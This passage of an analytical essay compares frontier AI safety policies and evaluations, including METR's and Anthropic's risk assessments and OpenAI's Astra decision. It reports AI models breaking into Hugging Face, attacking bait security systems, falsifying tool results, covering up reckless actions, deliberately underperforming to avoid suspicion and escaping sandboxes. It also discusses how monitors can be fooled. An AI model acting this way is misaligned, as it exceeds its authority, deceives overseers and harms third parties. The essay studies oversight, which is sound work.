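The threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, not how much of it AI contributes. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the overall pace hasn't risen. Version 3.4 added this clarification, and the company admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

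Past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have not trained dangerous goals into their models, even by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It also asks for a much higher standard of evidence. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so analysts would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic plans to assess its own models' propensities systematically, using mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and people who deliberately try to defeat the auditing methods.

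On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company reached this conclusion from the pace of its research as a whole and from forecasts about later models, not from the behaviour of the models it already had. The day before, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

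It is sensible to declare a threshold met based on a forecast, because this gives the developer time to prepare its propensity tests before the more dangerous model exists. But the policy ties some requirements to individual models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has crossed it.

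### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, each with a High and a Critical level. High capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Critical capabilities create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

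| Area | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

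Cybersecurity is the only area where the High level clearly requires safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's monitors and its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track every other risk. The framework also mentions a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy in a model that is High or Critical in any area, but does not require one.

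OpenAI requires only security controls for models that reach the High level in self-improvement, the area closest to Anthropic's trigger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, tentatively argues that using such models internally should also require misalignment safeguards. That seems right, because a model that helps build its successors could do great damage without hacking anything.

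To show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, OpenAI has to make at least one of five claims about each plausible known route to severe harm. It can argue that the model cannot cause the harm autonomously, reliably applies human values in unfamiliar situations, or reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. It can also argue that oversight would catch the harm, or that the model lacks the access to cause it.

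Only the claims about values and instructions concern disposition, and OpenAI could meet the requirement without using either. For example, it could remove the coding agent's permission to delete backups. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy both require the developer to address the risk of misalignment, but neither makes the decision depend on a measured propensity.

### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

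In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the models were working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, at the time. They were both able to break into a real company's systems and ready to do it without authorisation.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

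OpenAI was also developing a more capable model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On August 7 it announced that, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

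On August 18 OpenAI announced it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". It was holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

A capability that Astra might have was enough for OpenAI to demand evidence about the model's disposition and postpone training until it had more, even though the company had not found Astra to be misaligned. This is how an assessment duty is supposed to work, although the bad behaviour of other models at Hugging Face also influenced the decision. OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused much of the work on Astra, let the rest continue under stricter controls, and said it needed an approach that went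 beyond the current framework.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it mainly monitored frontier models in internal use and in major training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the runs it monitors.

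On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run, and on September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. In one assessment, Astra had built a chain of attacks that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI still judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Part of the evidence on disposition came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems, which served as bait, instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused a model permission to act, but a badly configured system left a way round the refusal, which Astra never tried to use.

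The fall from 56% to zero is strong evidence that OpenAI reduced the behaviour behind the incident, at least in this test. It is weaker evidence about other harmful behaviour, because the company designed the test knowing what to look for and had trained Astra to respect restrictions of this kind. OpenAI is also adding monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and is initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

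### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses ability as a trigger, but its first response is monitoring. The February 2025 version set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control. At the lower level, the company can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

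Google DeepMind planned to respond to the lower level with an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and left the response to the higher level to further research. As with Anthropic's threshold, a model could reach either level without any tendency to undermine anyone. But a monitor can be useful even if the company has no estimate of how often the model would misbehave, so this plan only partly obliges the company to assess propensity.

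The September 2025 version added procedures for addressing misalignment in models that could accelerate AI research to a destabilising degree. Google DeepMind already reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before releasing a model that had reached a relevant capability level. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments. These deployments matter for sabotage because a model can do much of its damage before the public uses it.

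The European Union's code of practice applies its safety chapter to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The amount of computation is a crude substitute for measured ability, since a smaller model with better algorithms can be more dangerous, but a developer can calculate it before any test or incident.

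The code names model propensities as a source of systemic risk, alongside capabilities and the conditions in which people use a model. Its examples of propensities include misalignment with human intentions or values, lawlessness, power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems. Developers who sign the code must consider such sources when they identify and analyse risks. But the evaluations it calls for may examine capabilities, propensities, access or effects, so the code doesn't clearly demand a propensity test for each risk. Signatories send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, which gives an outside body a regular chance to question them.

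### Triggers that come too late

The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models with High cyber capability, but a test run may not count as a deployment. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in production at the time would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to the runs in which its agents were practising attacks.

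When a duty starts with a capability test, some safeguards need to be in place before the test, based on what the developer expects the model to be able to do. This is because testers can only find out whether a model can break out of a sandbox by letting it try. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This practice and Anthropic's promise to report on models more capable than Opus 4.5 both rely on comparison with a named model, so nobody has to settle whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold before they take effect.

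Reports can also go out of date. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Six months bring a threefold scale-up at the normal pace in its example, and a ninefold one at double that pace. A schedule that was adequate before AI sped up research could leave readers with evidence about models much weaker than the latest ones. To reduce this problem, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. At the doubled pace, even 30 days would bring a scale-up of about 1.4 times.

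If developers have to assess propensity earlier, they will write more reports on models that turn out to be harmless. The best way to limit this extra work is to require little evidence at first. Under Anthropic's policy, a simple argument that the model's abilities are limited is enough while the risk is only plausible. The software company could use the same approach for a coding agent that still fails most attempts to get past the backup protections.

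### Reporting without a standard to pass

A company can fulfil a duty to report and still run a dangerous model. If the software company finds that its agent deletes backups in one task out of 500, publishes the figure accurately, and changes nothing, it has met the duty.

Anthropic's policy is partly open to this objection. At the misalignment threshold, Anthropic itself plans to report. Its call for a strong argument is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it expects to meet but says it can't follow unilaterally and unconditionally. Semafor reported that the rewritten policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

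Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with less careful companies, which is when it would be most tempted to accept weak evidence about propensity.

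Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was too rigid. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revised policy, points out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, so the earlier commitments were less binding than they seemed. These are fair reasons not to prescribe safeguards years in advance, but they don't explain why a developer couldn't specify which test results would make it stop.

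OpenAI does require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this would be the right aim for any dangerous capability and doesn't indicate how much evidence is enough. The commentary also questions behavioural tests, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would occur during testing.

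The Astra decision had the same weakness. OpenAI demanded stronger evidence of alignment, but its August announcement didn't specify what result would keep the large run on hold. OpenAI could have said, for example, that a single attempt to take the bait would extend the delay. Astra's clean result would then have been more persuasive, because outsiders would have known beforehand what counted as failure.

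### Developers as judges of their own case

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also decide whether the evidence about its behaviour is good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway.

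Between August 7 and August 28, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, chose how much evidence of alignment to require, judged that its new requirements were in place, and restarted the run. These judgments may all have been correct. In July, Nolan (2026) had reported in *Fortune* that AI safety experts said the models behind the Hugging Face incident might already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI's framework gave those experts no way to make the company say whether the models had crossed it.

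Outside review can help, even when it is voluntary. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one that reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish any disagreement with it, except for confidential information.

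Anthropic must commission such a review only when the trust asks for one or when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic itself judges which models are highly capable. It accepts that this isn't ideal, and thinks that in the best system third parties would probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The third parties would need to see all of a developer's propensity tests, because a company that chooses which results to show can make almost any model look well behaved.

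## How evaluators and developers weigh ability against inclination in practice

METR and Anthropic have each published detailed attempts to weigh evidence of capability and propensity together for models already working inside AI companies. METR works out how large a harm the agents could plausibly cause, while Anthropic builds a chain of claims that ends in a rating such as "very low". Huang's team instead turned its evidence into a single number.

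### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. At the software company, such a deployment might be copies of the coding agent running on servers that nobody had assigned to them.

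Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than product launches, it could include models that a company had never released.

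METR sorted its evidence into six key facts under means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to capability, propensity and opportunity as defined earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence for these facts. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of their own AI use, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would respond.

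METR judged motive mainly by what agents had done. It collected incidents from published company documents, private disclosures and its own tests, and rated each one on two scales. "Overreach" is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and "deceptiveness" covers the steps it took to avoid detection. A coding agent that openly deleted backups to free up space would rate high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. If it then falsified the log, it would rate higher on deceptiveness. METR also considered what companies' training methods rewarded, but put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment.

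METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so anyone reading it would probably notice a complicated plan. Company monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

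METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The potential harm was small because the agents lacked the means, or skill, to do more, especially in stealth and strategy. METR didn't rule out motive or opportunity. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses the findings, the section on means is titled "Brilliant idiots in data centres".

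This kind of reassurance doesn't last. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. That makes it harder to argue that models are safe because of what they can't do, since a test that the best models pass easily no longer shows their limits. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If agents have become good at stealth by then, METR will need stronger evidence about motive or opportunity to reach an equally reassuring conclusion.

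### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the public report, so METR had more independence than in its previous work with developers. But METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw.

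Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety.

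METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and they are unflattering. But METR avoids comparing the companies, which limits how a regulator could use the conclusions. A red line has to apply to a particular company's models, and "agents at these companies plausibly could" doesn't identify which company's agents came closest.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model might use its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* includes the same argument in an assessment of the whole company.

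Anthropic focused on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model would pursue across many situations and try to conceal. It argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have such goals to begin with, that an alignment assessment found no sign of them, and that the model could not have hidden them from the assessment.

Anthropic's prior expectation about Opus 4.6 rested largely on experience. The company had deployed the previous model, Opus 4.5, widely without seeing warning signs, and the two models were similar in training and ability. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to score the training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the world. None scored above 18, apart from a small minority that the grader failed to process. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the models tended to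 misbehave inconsistently or confess when pressed, which suggests that a small training error is unlikely to produce a coherent hidden goal. Anthropic accepts that experience with an earlier model counts only if that model was similar and not much less capable.

The alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 combined simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, and tests by outsiders. It found that the model sometimes sent emails without permission, aggressively acquired authentication tokens, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic thought a simple drive to complete assigned tasks explained this pattern well, and saw no sign of a more specific goal that the model would try to hide.

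The claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden such a goal is about capability. One piece of evidence was that the model miscalculated dates, ignored tools it had, and accidentally deleted files, even in coding work for which Anthropic had trained it intensively. A model this careless would probably reveal the goal by accident over thousands of monitored interactions. Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

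### How the capability claim supports the propensity claim

A clean alignment assessment is informative only if a model with a harmful goal would probably have failed it. Assuming that a model without such a goal always passes, the chance that a model which passed has one anyway is:

P(goal, given a pass) = P(goal) × P(missed) / [P(goal) × P(missed) + P(no goal)]

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any tests, that a model has a hidden harmful goal. If the assessment would miss such a goal 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model is so good at concealment that the assessment would miss the goal 80% of the time, the same clean result, from the same tests and answers, lowers it only to about 4%. As models get better at concealment, evidence about their propensities becomes less valuable, even if they still behave perfectly in tests.

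A model with a hidden goal might also conceal how good it is at hiding things. Anthropic concedes that it didn't train Opus 4.6 specifically for SHADE-Arena, so the model might have done better under other conditions. A second test measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice before release. The model performed so far below its apparent ability that Anthropic had no confidence in the results.

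Even taken at face value, the 18% figure is more reassuring about harms that require many covert steps than about harms that require only one. If each step independently has an 18% chance of success, a five-step plan succeeds about once in 5,000 tries, while a one-step plan succeeds almost once in five. Similarly, Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, but less against harms from one-off actions.

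Anthropic had a weaker case against what it calls context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in narrow situations. Testers may never try those situations, so the company relied more on its safeguards. It argued that Opus 4.6 would struggle to defeat them because the model couldn't do much complicated reasoning without writing it down, or carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic thus used limits on capability to support both its evidence about propensity and its confidence in the safeguards. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

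By then Anthropic had found it hard to treat these matters separately. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described the Opus 4 pilot, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The traditional approach, based on capability, alignment and control, proved inadequate for models that could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

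### A better-behaved model with more at stake

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company released only to selected customers. Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far.

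Anthropic explained this by comparing it to mountaineering. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Anthropic's staff similarly gave Mythos Preview broader work and more access, and supervised it less often, because it was more reliable.

The same thing could happen at the software company. Suppose its old coding agent caused damage in one task out of 500, and staff checked its commands, which kept the average loss to $500 per incident, or an expected $1 per task. A new agent causes damage in one task out of 5,000, but it has an administrator's password and little supervision, so the average loss is $20,000 per incident. The expected loss is now $4 per task, although the new agent causes damage a tenth as often.

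Mythos Preview's rare failures were more serious. It sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions appeared to cover this up. It also twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. When Anthropic first deployed the model internally, it hadn't realised how much risk the model posed. The most concerning early behaviour appeared during the company's own complex work, outside its evaluation suite. Anthropic then added training that penalised conduct such as destructive workarounds. All the severe incidents it observed came from versions that predated some of the most effective changes.

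The argument from limited capability had also become narrower. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be capable of every task in its risk scenarios if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the model's difficulty in acting covertly and reliably. On SHADE-Arena, the rate of undetected success in runs with long written reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8%. The model failed to keep a password secret through long conversations. Capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so experience with older models was weaker evidence.

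Some of these results were hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 did better than the more capable Mythos Preview at keeping the password and at performing an action at a specified low rate. Anthropic found this surprising but thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview had underperformed deliberately. But in a separate test, Mythos Preview knowingly submitted a lower-scoring answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic's alignment audit also missed a model that the company had trained to misbehave only in circumstances the audit didn't cover, although monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Anthropic was only moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't evade its assessment.

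The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

### How often a harmful model would try

Part of the case for monitoring depends on propensity. Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview ever attempted one of the harms in question, it would probably do so more than once, which would give the company several chances to notice. If a model has n good opportunities and independently takes each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attempt is:

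P(exactly one) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

If a model makes an attempt with probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the chance that it makes exactly one attempt is greatest when p = 1/n. For large n, that chance is about 37%. Anthropic points out that even at this rate, there is a 63% chance that the model makes either no attempt or at least two.

That is correct, but the 63% includes a 37% chance of no attempt. Among models that do make an attempt, about 58% make exactly one (0.37 divided by 0.63). At lower rates, single attempts are an even larger share. Anthropic's further point, that a model probably couldn't tune its rate so precisely, helps only if the model errs by trying too often. The argument works well for a model that misbehaves frequently, like the coding agent that deletes backups whenever space runs low. For a rare attempt at something irreversible, the developer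 should plan on having a single chance to catch it. Low rates limit the risk in another way, since most such models would never make an attempt.

### The risk model of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains the company's reasoning about misalignment more formally. It covers models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the report's definitions and claims in detail.

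Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned, whether or not anyone can observe it, if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have).

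The company then divides misalignment by whether it is known and how widely it occurs. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would arise across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it would arise only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The unknown kinds count if they are severe enough to contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or weakening safety research. For each kind:

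Risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. The risk the model covers is the sum of the three products. Anthropic assigns words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? (P) | Expected harm (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, by definition likely | Low | Low: safeguards would likely work |
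| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Fairly low: safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work |
| Unknown, context-dependent | One claim covers P and H together: low | See P | Low: safeguards would likely work |

Each row is reassuring for a different reason. Known misalignment certainly or almost certainly exists, so reassurance depends on it doing little harm and on safeguards working. For pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, reassurance depends mostly on the misalignment not existing, because a company that had missed it completely could hardly be confident of containing it. thezvi rejects even the claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to work in that case.

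P is largely a judgment about propensity. H and U also depend on capability, since a more skilled model can do more with its access and is better at getting around safeguards. Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports most of the terms in the formula, though it isn't a term itself. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. For example, if better concealment raised P for pervasive misalignment from 1% to 4% and U from 30% to 90%, the risk would be 12 times as high, even with H unchanged.

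Anthropic's remaining claims are about what the sum leaves out. It argues that its eight routes are a sufficient guide to the danger, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" in February and April. In June it corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 documentation, which had mistakenly described alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section rated it "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). On August 14, Anthropic published a Risk Report that raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

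None of the factors in the formula accounts for the change. According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. This is sensible, because an incident that the analysis didn't anticipate is a reason to trust the whole analysis less, even if nobody can say which factor was wrong.

The arguments may never have supported "very low". thezvi points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total risk must be at least "low". This follows if the word means the same thing in both ratings, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than any of its parts. But "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose tenfold. thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

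### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the Opus 4 pilot, which it examined in October 2025 (METR, 2025). For the Opus 4.6 report, METR saw an unredacted text. It reviewed the February 11 version and expected the public text to change to resemble a revised one (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help.

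METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August argument. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review with this level of access can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but can't establish whether Anthropic left anything out.

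METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but disagreed about how far capabilities had advanced and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a test of how many past problems from its own research a model could diagnose. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

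METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders are therefore poorly placed to settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters for misalignment as well as for research, because if models' skills are growing faster, the claim that they lack the skill to deceive their developers will stop being true sooner.

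thezvi, who had only the public text, disputed the misalignment argument itself. The evidence that models lack covert abilities comes mostly from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations. thezvi also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. And the eight routes to catastrophe are ones that Anthropic has already thought about and prepared for, so success against them is weak evidence about routes it hasn't considered.

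The most damaging objection concerns Anthropic's view that context-dependent misalignment is less severe than a coherent goal pursued everywhere. thezvi replies that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. A model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high would have a low average rate of misbehaviour, but the expected harm from each occurrence would be very high. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged that a model's inclination to cause harm might be correlated with good opportunities to do so. If so, a low average rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves when the stakes are high.

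### The same conduct under two definitions of motive

Suppose the coding agent deletes the backups to free up space for its task, then alters the log. METR would count this as evidence of motive even if the agent had no goal beyond finishing the task, and would rate how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it hid.

In its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated similar behaviour as excessive eagerness that was unlikely to contribute to any of the routes to catastrophe it considered. Under the August model, such behaviour counts as known misalignment but has a low expected harm. Throughout, Anthropic is mainly concerned about a model persistently pursuing a goal that it conceals.

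Each definition suits the harm its users had in mind. METR's broader definition is better for small rogue deployments, because an agent could start unauthorised copies of itself just to get more computing power for its current task. Keeping such a deployment running for months while people tried to stop it would probably require a goal that outlasts the task. But the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI's models were working through a hacking test, suggests that task-driven behaviour can do more damage than Anthropic assumed in its February argument.

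Anthropic's threat model has also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update excluded "honest mistakes". If the coding agent deleted the backups because it misread a file name, the February assessment would cover the loss, but the April one would not. The two ratings of "very low" therefore measure slightly different risks.

The two organisations also combine their findings differently. METR checks whether means, motive and opportunity are all plausibly present for a harm of a certain size, then repeats the check for larger harms until one factor is missing. This sets an upper limit on the harm but doesn't estimate how likely smaller harms are, and "plausibly" could cover a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

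Anthropic's method describes likelihood in words such as "unlikely", which are hard to combine. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the chance of two unlikely steps both happening is 4% if they are independent, but could be close to 20% if both depend on the same hidden skill. Anthropic's formula makes it easier to see which factor each conclusion depends on and where more evidence would be most useful.

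METR's method would be easier to turn into a red line than a rule against exceeding "low" risk, because that rule would first need a definition of "low". Under METR's method, a regulator could forbid companies from using agents that could plausibly keep a rogue deployment running despite an active investigation, and require them to show which of the three factors was missing.

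## How far good behaviour in tests can excuse high capability

A propensity discount is any reduction in safeguards that a capable model gets because it behaved well in tests. So far METR and Anthropic have relied heavily on arguments about what models can't do. Those arguments get weaker with each generation of models, so developers will increasingly want good behaviour to count instead.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good candidate for such a discount. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

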